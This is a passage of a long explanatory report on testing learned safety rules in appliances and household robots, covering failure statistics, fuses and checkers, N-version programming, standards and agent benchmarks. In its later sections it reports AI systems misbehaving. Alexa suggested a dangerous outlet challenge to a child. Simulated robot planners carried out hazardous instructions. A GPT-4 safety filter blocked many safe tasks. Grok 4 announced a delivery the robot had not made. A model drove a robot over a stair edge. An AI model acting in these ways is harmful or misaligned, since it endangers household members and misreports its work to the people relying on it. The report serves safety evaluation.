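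Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. If the observer knew nothing beforehand, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a stove, an observer who starts by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees the rule catch *n* hazards out of *n*, should give it this chance of catching the next *n* as well:

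(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1)

A perfect score on NIST's 39 ignitions would justify only about a 51% probability (40/79) of a perfect score on 39 more.

An observer may also have evidence from before the test, such as experience with similar products or a careful development process. Littlewood and Strigini object that, for an extremely low failure rate, this evidence would have to be almost convincing without the test. An engineer assessing a bimetal thermostat can draw on decades of service by nearly identical parts, but a learned rule has less evidence of this kind. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on aircraft, trains and cars, notes that data essentially determine what a learned component does, whereas instructions determine what a conventional program does. A reviewer would learn much less about a learned rule's behavior from 200,000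 sensor readings than about a conventional program's behavior from its instructions.

Prior knowledge and a small test can still be enough to tell a low miss rate from a very high one. The manufacturer of the million cooktops was 90% confident in a miss rate of 1% and saw a 10% chance that it was 30%. A rule with a 30% miss rate catches ten fires in a row only 2.8% of the time, so ten fires without a miss would reduce that 10% chance to about 0.3%. But the manufacturer's doubt was about whether pans smoke differently in customers' kitchens, so the ten fires would have to happen in kitchens like theirs. Ten more in the laboratory would hardly reduce the doubt. Telling two low miss rates apart takes far more fires. If the manufacturer considered miss rates of 1% and 0.01% equally likely, catching all 39 ignitions would only move the odds to about 40:60.

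Appliances can gather this evidence faster than aircraft because there are so many more of them. The fleet of a million cooktops meets about 4,000 hazards a year, so it would meet 30,000 in seven and a half years. But this evidence arrives after the sale, at the customers' risk, and a missed hazard counts only if the manufacturer hears about it. If the manufacturer learns of a share *r* of the misses, then *n* hazards with no reported misses would put the miss rate below about 3/(*n* × *r*). If one miss in ten is reported, a year without reports would show a miss rate below 0.75%, compared with 0.075% if every miss were reported. The manufacturer also has to estimate *n*, which is difficult because nobody can tell after a shut-off whether the pan would have caught fire.

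### Testing where failures are likely

By staging fires, a laboratory can measure how often a rule misses hazards in far fewer trials than ordinary use would require. On the million cooktops, where a hazard arises in one session in 100,000, a rule that misses 1% of hazards misses one in every ten million ordinary sessions, but one in every 100 staged hazards. The tester can multiply the miss rate from the staged trials by the base rate of hazards to estimate how often the rule would miss one in ordinary use.

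Importance sampling applies the same idea among the hazards themselves. The tester stages difficult hazards more often than they occur in homes, then corrects for having done so:

estimated miss rate = (1/*n*) × the sum, over the hazards missed, of *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is how common hazard *x* is among real hazards and *Q*(*x*) is how common it is in the test.

Suppose 1% of pan fires start in woks, and the developer suspects that the rule handles woks badly. The laboratory stages 100 test fires in woks and 100 in other pans. The rule misses 20 of the wok fires and none of the others. Each wok fire has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated miss rate is 20 × 0.02 / 200 = 0.2%. An ordinary sample of 200 fires would have included about two in woks, and the rule would have had a two-in-three chance of missing none of the 200.

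The estimate is reliable only if the developer's suspicion is right. Each fire in another kind of pan has a weight of 1.98, so one miss among them would raise the estimate from 0.2% to about 1.2%. If such misses exist but are rare, most tests of this size will not contain one, and the estimate will usually be too low. The developer also has to know how common wok fires are. A kind of fire that the test leaves out contributes nothing to the estimate, however often the rule would miss it.

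In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used a learned model, rather than the developer's suspicion, to predict where failures would occur. They tested simulated agents, including a humanoid trained to stay on its feet. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes. By the zero-failure bound, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than the agent was trained on, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

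The agent had fallen much more often earlier in its training, so the researchers used records of those falls to train a second network to predict how likely a fall was from a given starting posture. To search for failures, the computer drew many postures from the normal range, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. Across five agents, the median search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. That reduced 77 hours of computing to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

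Finding one fall does not show how often the agent falls, so Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate the failure rate by importance sampling. They needed about 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. That is about 34 times fewer episodes, whereas finding a failure took about 3,100 times fewer. Estimating the rate is harder because a good estimate has to account for all the ways the agent fails, while a search can stop at the first failure.

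Their method also helped them choose between agents. In random tests of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell, so the tests could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one they could expect to pick by random testing.

The method's central assumption is that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. A half-trained stove guard might miss every kind of faint smoke, while the finished one misses only smoke from woks. Testers following the predictor would then try the wrong pans. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of tests, but the random tests would probably miss a very rare failure. The simulated humanoid could also fall thousands of times without damage, whereas a cooktop maker would have to set real fires, and even 15,000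 of them would be about half the number that the zero-failure bound requires for a miss rate of 0.01%. The method would be more useful for choosing which few hundred pans to burn, or for searching a simulator for suspicious cases to try with real oil.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast language-model failures that are too rare to appear in a test. These models choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a harmless answer in a test still has some probability of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each test question, measure how the highest probabilities grow with the number of questions, and extend the trend. They report useful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they tested.

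A stove guard's decisions usually involve no chance, but its scores still show how close it came to missing a fire. Suppose the device acts on scores of 0.5 or more and a laboratory stages 1,000 fires. It misses none, but 100 of the fires score below 0.9, ten score below 0.8 and one scores below 0.7. Each time the threshold drops by 0.1, a tenth as many fires score below it. If that pattern continues, one fire in 100,000 will score below 0.5 and be missed. This is a much stronger claim than the zero-failure bound, which allows a miss rate of up to 0.3% for the same test.

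The extra strength comes entirely from the assumption that the trend continues. In the D-Fire images that Sandireddy used to calibrate fire cameras, the detectors gave some fires a score of zero. The scores of easy fires would not have predicted that group, because missing a fire completely is not an extreme case of detecting it slightly less well. A forecast like this can warn a manufacturer that misses are likely, since a cluster of scores just above the threshold is a bad sign whatever the exact trend, but it is much weaker evidence that misses are rare.

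*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares importance sampling with extrapolation from the models' internal values, rather than their final scores, on small language models. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain random sampling. However, Wu and Hilton specified exactly which inputs the models would receive and how often, and no manufacturer can do that for appliances in its customers' kitchens.

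### Evidence after a software update

All of this evidence applies to only one version of the rule. Delseny and colleagues avoid the problem of later changes by limiting their analysis to components that finish learning before they enter service, but a connected appliance may get a new rule several times a year.

Even a small improvement to a learned rule can change its decisions in other situations. Someone who edits one line of a conventional program can often trace which parts the edit affects, but retraining adjusts the whole rule at once. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a learned rule. The family of candidate rules may not contain a perfect one, the training data are only a sample, and the computer's search may stop before it finds the best candidate. Adding wok fires to the training data changes the sample, and the new search may also stop at a different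 candidate. The updated rule might catch the wok fires but miss butter in a steel pan, which the old rule always caught.

Strictly, then, the count of hazards caught without a miss restarts at zero with every update. If the manufacturer of the million cooktops releases a new version every three months, each version encounters about 1,000 hazards. Even with perfect reporting and no misses, 1,000 hazards can show only that a version's miss rate is below 0.3%, however many years the product is on sale.

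Unlike the simulated humanoid, a stove guard does not affect the readings it receives until it acts, so a manufacturer can test a new version on recorded readings without burning anything. But this only works while the sensors stay the same, and the recordings lose their value as a test once developers have used them to correct the guard's decision rule. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replayed the situations in which the humanoid had fallen during training. This often found a failure faster than random testing did, but one agent passed every replay and still fell in other situations. A manufacturer therefore needs to keep some recordings from its developers, and to replace them as the developers learn what is in them.

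The manufacturer can also run the new rule silently beside the old one in customers' homes and record where they disagree. If they agree on 4,000 hazards in a row, they disagree on less than about 0.075% of hazards, and the new rule's miss rate can exceed the old one's by no more than that. Agreement over all sessions is much weaker evidence. Two rules that disagree in only one session in a million would disagree 400 times a year across the fleet. If all 400 were hazards that only the old rule caught, the update would have added ten percentage points to the miss rate. But 400 recordings a year are few enough for staff to examine every one.

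## Physical limits that hold when the learned rule is wrong

Even if a manufacturer cannot prove that its learned rule almost never fails, it can build the appliance so that a failure does little harm. Kaestner's lecture slides for software engineers, *From Models to Production Systems*, give the example of a smart toaster that must not burn the kitchen. The developer could try to make the model safe, for instance by having it learn a maximum toasting time, but Kaestner notes that safety is hard to guarantee that way. The alternatives outside the model are ordinary code that ends toasting after a fixed time, a fixed rule that shuts the toaster down if it gets too hot, and a thermal fuse.

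### How a thermal fuse stops a bad decision

Suppose a toaster has a camera and a learned rule that keeps the heater on until the bread looks brown, and its only safeguard is a thermal fuse. A smear of butter on the camera's window makes every slice look pale. The toast is done after two minutes, but the heater stays on, and after four minutes the bread is black and smoking and the casing is much hotter than in normal use. The fuse, which is in the heater's supply wire, contains a pellet that melts at a fixed temperature. When the pellet melts, a spring separates the contacts and the current stops, whatever the software's output. The toaster will not work until someone replaces the fuse, but the kitchen is unharmed.

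The lecture slides for *Planning for Mistakes* point out that a safeguard of this kind works without detecting the mistake. That makes it much easier to test than a learned rule. A laboratory can wire the heater permanently on and check that the fuse opens in time. The same test covers butter on the camera, an unfamiliar bread and a software bug, because each has the same effect on the heater. The manufacturer does not need to know which breads cause the rule to fail, or how common they are.

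The fuse responds only to the temperature at its own location, so the bread may catch fire before the fuse gets hot enough to blow. The casing therefore has to contain a burning slice for a short time, and a toaster under a curtain is dangerous even if its fuse works perfectly.

*Safety*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Planning for Mistakes*, uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to distinguish reliability from safety. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure can make a thinner-walled tank safer. A more accurate browning rule is like the thicker wall because it makes failures rarer without making them milder.

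### Interlocks and simple supervisors

A thermal fuse is a hardware limiter, a part that bounds what a device can do. An interlock instead blocks a dangerous combination of states, such as a microwave oven heating with its door open. Switches on the oven door cut the power when someone opens it.

Both are crude because they allow everything up to the limit and nothing beyond it. A more flexible arrangement is the doer-checker pattern, in which a simple component (the checker) supervises a complex one (the doer) and overrides it when something goes wrong. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a learned model that controls a train's speed. A separate safety controller reads a gyroscope and brakes if the train leans dangerously in a curve. The controller only has to measure the lean, so it does not need to work out the right speed for the curve.

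The checker can be simple because it only compares a temperature with a fixed number, whereas the learned rule in a toaster has to judge when a slice is done. An engineer can read all of the checker's code and work out what it will do for every possible temperature reading. The checker can also act earlier and less drastically than a fuse, by turning the heater down or ending the toasting cycle, so the toaster still works afterward.

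Unlike a fuse, a checker can intervene only if it can detect the problem. *Planning for Mistakes* notes that recognising a wrong prediction directly is usually hard, since a component that could do so reliably would make the prediction unnecessary. Checkers therefore rely on indirect signs, such as a leaning train or a hot casing. A cooktop checker could measure the pan's temperature. Suppose a burner on full power would eventually heat a pan from 20 °C to 600 °C, with the 250-second time constant from the *HomeLoop* simulator. The pan would reach 300 °C after about 2 minutes 45 seconds and 410 °C, roughly where oil ignites, after about 4 minutes 40 seconds. A checker that cuts the power at 300 °C would act nearly two minutes before the oil ignites, without having to recognise smoke. It would also prevent cooking that needs a hotter pan, such as blackening fish, and owners who cook that way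 may look for a way to bypass it.

### When two safeguards fail together

Two safeguards can make a dangerous failure extremely rare, provided that they fail independently. Suppose the toaster's learned rule leaves the heater on dangerously long once in 10,000 uses, and the fuse fails to open once in 100,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when it has to act. If the failures are independent, they coincide in

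1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 uses

Now suppose that 1% of the rule's failures have a cause that also disables the fuse. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A power surge, for instance, might damage the electronics and also open a path for the current around the fuse. With *p* for the rule's failure rate, *q* for the fuse's and *c* for the share of the rule's failures that also disable the fuse,

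joint failure rate = *p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*]

When *c* is 1%, the result is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than if the failures were independent. The table applies this to a million toasters that each make toast once a day.

| Safeguards | Dangerous failures per use | Dangerous failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule alone | 1 in 10,000 | 36,500 |
| With a fuse, independent failures | 1 in a billion | 0.4 |
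| With a fuse, 1% common cause | about 1 in a million | 365 |
| With a fuse ten times as reliable, 1% common cause | about 1 in a million | 365 |
| With the original fuse, 0.1% common cause | about 1 in 10 million | 37 |

When some failures share a common cause, a more reliable fuse hardly helps. Making the fuse ten times as reliable prevents about one dangerous failure every three years, while reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 1% to 0.1% prevents more than 300 a year.

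The table also shows why a toaster should not rely on its fuse alone. Fuses would open about 36,500 times a year, disabling a household's toaster each time. If a time limit in the code catches 99% of the rule's failures, only about 365 toasters a year need a new fuse.

A manufacturer can hardly measure *c* by testing. To show with 95% confidence that *c* is below one in 100,000, the level at which common causes stop dominating, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 rule failures in which the fuse still worked. The fleet would take about eight years to produce that many, and the manufacturer would have to hear about every one. Wiring the heater to stay on in a laboratory doesn't help, because that test leaves out whatever made the rule fail.

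The manufacturer can instead search the design for common causes. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends fault trees, which start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of events that could produce it. A minimal cut set is a combination in which every event is needed to produce the accident. For a toaster with all of Kaestner's safeguards, one such set contains four events: the learned rule fails, the time limit fails, the temperature rule fails and the fuse fails. But the learned rule, the time limit and the temperature rule may all run on one processor. If the processor freezes with the heater on, the cut set shrinks to two events, the freeze and the failed fuse. The same happens if the relay that switches the heater sticks on, because all the software acts through that relay.

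In the textbook's example, a crash in the software that reads a train door's sensor could let the door close on a passenger. The remedy is to make the door stay open when the software does not respond. A toaster could have a circuit that keeps the heater on only while the processor sends regular pulses, so the heater would switch off if the processor froze. The relay could still stick, which is a good reason to put the fuse in the supply wire, where it can cut the current without the relay.

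A fuse can also fail without anyone noticing. A toaster still works normally if its fuse is broken but conducts, or if somebody has replaced a blown fuse with a piece of wire, so the owner finds out only when the fuse needs to cut the current.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

A second program costs less per toaster than an extra part, so a manufacturer may want to use software as the backup. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program passed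 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But the programs tended to fail on the same tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed at once on two of them.

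The figures for individual pairs are even more striking. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. Independent failures would have coincided about 0.3 times in a million tests. In fact, the Irvine program failed on every one of the 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. As a backup for the Virginia program, it would not have supplied a single correct answer when one was needed. (Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so the two may have been wrong in different ways, and a comparison of their outputs could still have revealed a problem.)

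Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They stress that their result holds for one application and does not mean that multiple versions are useless, only that they are less reliable than independence would predict.

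In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems that write software. Of 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity behind the common faults in their experiment.

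Ron and colleagues also measured how much a backup helps despite the shared failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Voting helped, but if the programs had failed independently, a group would have failed less than once on average. A manufacturer that multiplied the individual failure rates would overestimate the benefit by a factor of several hundred.

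For a toaster, I think this favours the fuse over a second program, and even more over a second learned rule. Butter on the window could mislead any program that uses the camera, but it doesn't change the temperature at which the fuse's pellet melts. Hardware can share weaknesses too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

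If a device has a safe state, two programs can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that switched the signals to red whenever its two programs disagreed. A cooktop could likewise cut the power when its two programs disagree. This fails only if both programs make the same mistake at the same time, but every false alarm from either one interrupts the cooking.

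### What the standards require

Appliance standards have long distinguished software that runs a device from software that keeps it safe. IEC 60730, the international standard for automatic electrical controls, sorts control functions into three classes. Safety does not depend on Class A functions, such as those of a room thermostat. Class B functions prevent the appliance from becoming unsafe. Class C functions, like those of a gas burner controller, prevent special hazards such as explosions.

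The software's class depends on what else protects the user. If the fuse alone keeps the toaster safe, the browning rule can be in Class A, however complicated it is. If the manufacturer leaves out the fuse and relies on software to switch off the heater, that software is at least in Class B and must meet much stricter requirements.

IEC 60335-1, the general safety standard for household appliances, includes tests that defeat a temperature control and introduce faults into the electronics one at a time to check that the appliance stays safe. If safety during these tests depends on a programmable circuit, the standard requires a disciplined development process and measures against faults such as corrupted memory, a stopped clock or a program that jumps to the wrong place.

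These self-tests suit a time limit or a temperature check better than a learned rule. If butter on a toaster's camera made a slice look pale, the rule could burn the bread and still pass every self-test, because the memory would be intact, the clock would be running and the program would be executing every instruction correctly.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A learned stove guard is AI inside a safety function. The toaster with a fuse is AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function, and is much easier to justify because nobody has to prove that the learned rule is right.

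TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but no binding requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. A more formal successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. ISO/IEC registered the part containing the requirements as a project in May 2024. The part with application examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project listing. Until the work is finished, a manufacturer that wants to rely on a learned rule for safety has guidance but no finished specification from this project.

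### The National Academies' conclusions

The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap between the accuracy of learned components and the failure rates that safety-critical systems require. Its report covers the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and focuses on vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, but much of the reasoning also applies to kitchen appliances. The committee says learned components will never be perfect and the whole system must be designed to allow for their errors, for example with extra sensors, fault detection and cautious behaviour under uncertainty. A car that cannot identify an object ahead should slow down and scan it again. By analogy, a cooktop that cannot interpret a reading could turn down the heat and keep measuring.

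At a webinar about the report, the committee's chair, George Pappas, called safety filters and guardrails "the most immediate challenge that we face" (Frueh 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Committee member Thomas Dietterich wants systems to detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup.

The National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a chapter of the committee's report, also proposes a way to improve the learned components. Developers would start from a catalogue of scenarios and set a separate accuracy target for each, so that better accuracy in common situations cannot come at the expense of rare ones. A separate team with its own data would then check every scenario. For a cooktop, the catalogue might include a gas burner with the hood off, a wok, and a pan of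 butter.

No catalogue is complete, so the committee recommends that each learned component have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. But a network learns to represent only the differences that mattered in training. If all the pans in the recordings were metal, the detector might fail to flag a glass one. The committee acknowledges that developers cannot check before a product goes on sale whether their data varied in all the ways that matter. It therefore calls for continued collection of new cases and retraining, and for independent analysis of incidents and near misses.

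The committee recommended better components and better systems, and the importance of each depends on the appliance. A toaster with a good fuse can be safe even if its browning rule is mediocre. A fuse cannot make up for a poor detector in a smoke alarm, because the danger comes from outside the alarm.

### Harm that a limiter cannot prevent

A limiter restricts what an appliance does, so it cannot prevent harm caused by what the appliance fails to do. A smoke alarm, for example, has no safe state, and a second detector with a different type of sensor can help but may also miss a fire. Even on a stove, cutting the power does not put out a dishcloth that has caught fire next to the burner.

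A fuse also cannot prevent harm from bad advice. *Safety* points out that software can cause harm by presenting results that people act on, such as a program that suggests an unsafe radiation treatment to a doctor. A kitchen assistant that recommends pouring water on burning oil could injure someone while using hardly any electricity. A developer can filter the advice with a list of forbidden words, but a cooking assistant needs the words "pour", "water" and "pan".

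Harm can also occur within the permitted range. A limit has to allow every normal use, and an action that is normal in one situation may be dangerous in another. A toaster that allows four minutes for a frozen slice can set a dry one on fire in less time. A cap on the force of a home robot's arm can prevent crushed fingers, but tipping a pan of hot oil off the stove may take no more force than opening the fridge. A designer who thinks of the pan can forbid the arm to go near the stove, but nobody can list all such situations in advance for a robot that does many jobs around the house.

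## Language models and general-purpose robots in the home

In 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, for a challenge. She had been following a gym teacher's exercises on YouTube and wanted another one. According to 9to5Mac's *Amazon responds after Alexa encourages dangerous penny challenge*, Alexa suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touching a penny to the exposed prongs.

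Alexa took that answer from the web, as it does when it has no answer of its own, according to The Independent. The source was an article warning parents about the challenge. The software found a passage that matched the request but left out the warning around it, including the line "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" soon after.

Amazon told CNN that it had quickly fixed the error, according to East Idaho News' *Amazon’s Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket*. The Washington Examiner says the fix was meant to keep Alexa from recommending such physical challenges from search results. When 9to5Mac tried similar requests afterwards, Alexa offered a game called Fortnite Challenge Roulette or a definition of the word "challenge".

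Nest had removed the hazard in its smoke alarm by disabling one gesture, but Amazon could not disable question answering, which is what people buy the speaker for. Although it could block one kind of answer, a child who asks for a magic trick or a science experiment could also get a dangerous answer.

### Actions that nobody listed

A stove guard has to recognise one hazard and has one main action, cutting the power. Its maker can stage that hazard and count how often the guard misses it. A robot that takes spoken instructions has no such short list of hazards and actions. Typically, a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word) turns a request into a plan such as "find the potato, pick it up, put it in the microwave", and a second program turns each step into movements.

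Even a few kinds of action allow an enormous number of plans. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated household robots with 17 kinds of action, and most of its simpler tasks took no more than eight steps. Choosing one of 17 actions at each of eight steps gives about seven billion possible sequences, before counting the objects involved. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but the rest are still too many to check one by one. The same action can also be harmless or dangerous depending on the object. For example, a robot can safely microwave a potato, but a whole egg can explode.

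The same request can also lead to different plans, because language models generate text with some randomness or because the user words the request slightly differently. A tester who watches a robot put a pan away safely has therefore seen only one of its possible responses to that request.

### Unsafe plans in a simulated home

Yin and colleagues tested whether such robots refuse dangerous instructions. Their benchmark has 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 hazardous and 300 safe. They compared nine designs for a robot's planner. All used the language model GPT-4, and none included a reminder about safety.

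The simplest tasks were direct instructions, 300 hazardous and 300 safe. ReAct, the most cautious of the nine designs, refused 10% of the hazardous instructions, and six designs refused almost none. Judging by the final state of the simulated home, the designs carried out 16% to 60% of the hazardous instructions.

The design that carried out only 16% was not careful. It refused nothing and was simply bad at planning. To separate caution from incompetence, Yin and colleagues compared success on safe and hazardous instructions, leaving out the ones that the robot refused:

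deliberate failure = success rate on safe tasks − success rate on hazardous tasks

If a robot completes 70% of the safe tasks and 55% of the hazardous ones, for example, then of the 45% of hazardous tasks it doesn't complete, 15 percentage points count as deliberate avoidance and 30 as bad planning. This assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, which is plausible because their plans have about the same average length. In every design, the robot refused or deliberately failed no more than about a quarter of the hazardous tasks. Bad planning prevented more harm than caution did, and that protection disappears as robots get better at planning.

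Another 100 tasks described a hazard at four levels of abstraction, from "Placing eggs in the microwave and turning it on" to "Causing harm to property". ReAct refused 19% of the most concrete versions and 48% of the most abstract ones. The models detected danger more reliably when the instruction named it, but household requests are usually concrete and rarely name the harm.

The last 50 tasks were longer, and each contained a safety requirement. In one, the robot had to cook a potato on a burner, turn the burner off within two steps, and then water a plant. These are the results for four of the designs:

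| Design | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Not completed | Unsafe share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KARMA | 70% | 11% | 19% | 14% |
| Lota-Bench | 49% | 28% | 23% | 36% |
| ReAct | 4% | 8% | 88% | 67% |
| CoELA | 2% | 2% | 96% | 50% |

CoELA had the fewest unsafe completions because it completed almost no tasks. ReAct, the most cautious design on direct instructions, broke the safety requirement in about four of the six long tasks it finished, though this is a small sample. KARMA, which has a memory module, did best, so remembering that a burner is on may help more in long tasks than general caution.

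An uncompleted task can also be unsafe. A robot that lights the burner and then gets stuck before watering the plant has left the burner on, but the three categories do not distinguish this from never starting.

Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4 inspect each planned step and stop the robot if the step looked unsafe. The filter blocked some of the hazardous instructions but also many safe ones, and it hardly helped with the long tasks. Turning on a burner is a normal step, and the danger comes from what the robot does or forgets afterwards. Combining parts of several designs raised safe completion of the long tasks from 50% to 84%, but the robot refused direct hazardous instructions no more often than before.

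GPT-4 is an old model, so its exact percentages are a poor guide to how a robot on sale in 2026 would perform. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on the long tasks but only slightly better on the other two kinds. The scores are also somewhat rough, because GPT-4 judged many of the plans and agreed with human raters about 90% of the time.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a larger benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the robots perceived the hazard but failed to plan around it. Tests of judgement alone therefore give limited evidence of how safely a robot will act. One such test is Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). The model is given a scene and an instruction, and sometimes a "constitution" of written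 rules, and judges whether the instruction is desirable. Its answer is then compared with human judgement. A model could do well on such questions and still put eggs in the microwave when making breakfast.

### A real robot and a flight of stairs

Simulators also leave out much of what goes wrong in a real building. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could deliver butter by controlling a small wheeled robot without arms. The model could look through the camera, read a map, drive, and exchange messages with people. The six tasks included finding a package by the door and waiting until the recipient had taken the butter. Each of six models attempted each task five times.

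The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts. Three people who steered the same robot remotely through a building they did not know averaged 95%. When the recipient had left the expected place, none of the models noticed and asked where they were. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later.

These are failures to complete a task, and most would only annoy the household. Some even include promising behavior. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively identified the bag that held the butter, tried to get a closer look, got lost and ended the attempt. Sharrock and colleagues scored this as a failure but point out that seeking more information when uncertain is usually desirable.

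The score did not include the more worrying events. During testing, a model tried to drive the robot down a flight of stairs. After the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, it began to avoid stairs, but it often failed to distinguish them from ramps. When it drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn the researchers, it misjudged the movement and the robot fell over the edge.

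The researchers note that nobody can write down every such physical constraint for a more complex robot. A simple edge sensor that stops the wheels can prevent falls down stairs whatever plan the model outputs, but many household hazards have no equivalent sensor.

Five attempts per task are also too few to establish reliability. Three models found the package in all five attempts, but by the same calculation as for staged fires, a model that fails 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of doing that. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five attempts at a task that required planning a route in stages, but the researchers attributed this to luck because the robot had drifted around a corner after repeated failures.

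### Once, on average and every time

A demonstration video shows that a robot can do something once. A benchmark usually reports how often it succeeds on average. The owner of a home robot needs it to succeed every time, or at least to fail harmlessly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *k* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

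chance of success every time = *p*^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | At least once in 5 | All 5 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99.5% | 90% |

A robot that succeeds half the time will almost certainly be filmed succeeding within five takes. One that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. At ten tasks a day, it fails about 37 times a year. To have an even chance of a year without failure, it would need to succeed about 99.98% of the time.

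A robot's attempts at a chore are not independent, so its average success rate does not determine how often it succeeds on every attempt. Suppose one robot always succeeds at nine of its ten chores and always fails at the tenth, while another has a 10% chance of failing each time it does any chore. Both succeed 90% of the time. If each robot does every chore five times, the first succeeds all five times on 90% of its chores, and the second on about 59%. Because the first robot always fails at the same chore, its owner can learn to do that one by hand.

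Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference as outcome consistency. If *p*_t is the success rate on task *t*, then

consistency = the average over all tasks of (2*p*_t − 1)²

The first robot scores 1, because it always succeeds or always fails at a given chore, and the second scores 0.64. A consistent robot can still be unsafe, since it might put eggs in the microwave every time, but a consistent failure is much easier to find in a test.

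### Consistency from 2024 to 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying out a series of actions, but on computers rather than in homes. The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each model did each task five times.

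The models became much more accurate over those two years, but their overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low in every model, and random word choice was not the main cause. Where possible, the researchers set the models to always take the most likely word, but the results still varied. They attribute this variation to causes such as rounding differences and server load.

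Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. The consistency formula may also explain part of the difference, because it gives a model 1 on a task it always fails and 0 on a task it completes half the time. A model can therefore be expected to lose some consistency as it goes from incapable to competent. This middle stage is awkward for a robot's owner, because the robot may fail at a chore it completed the day before.

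Other parts of reliability improved unevenly. Recent models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying their own wrong answers, which a robot would need to do to stop and ask. Most performed well when a tool failed, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning.

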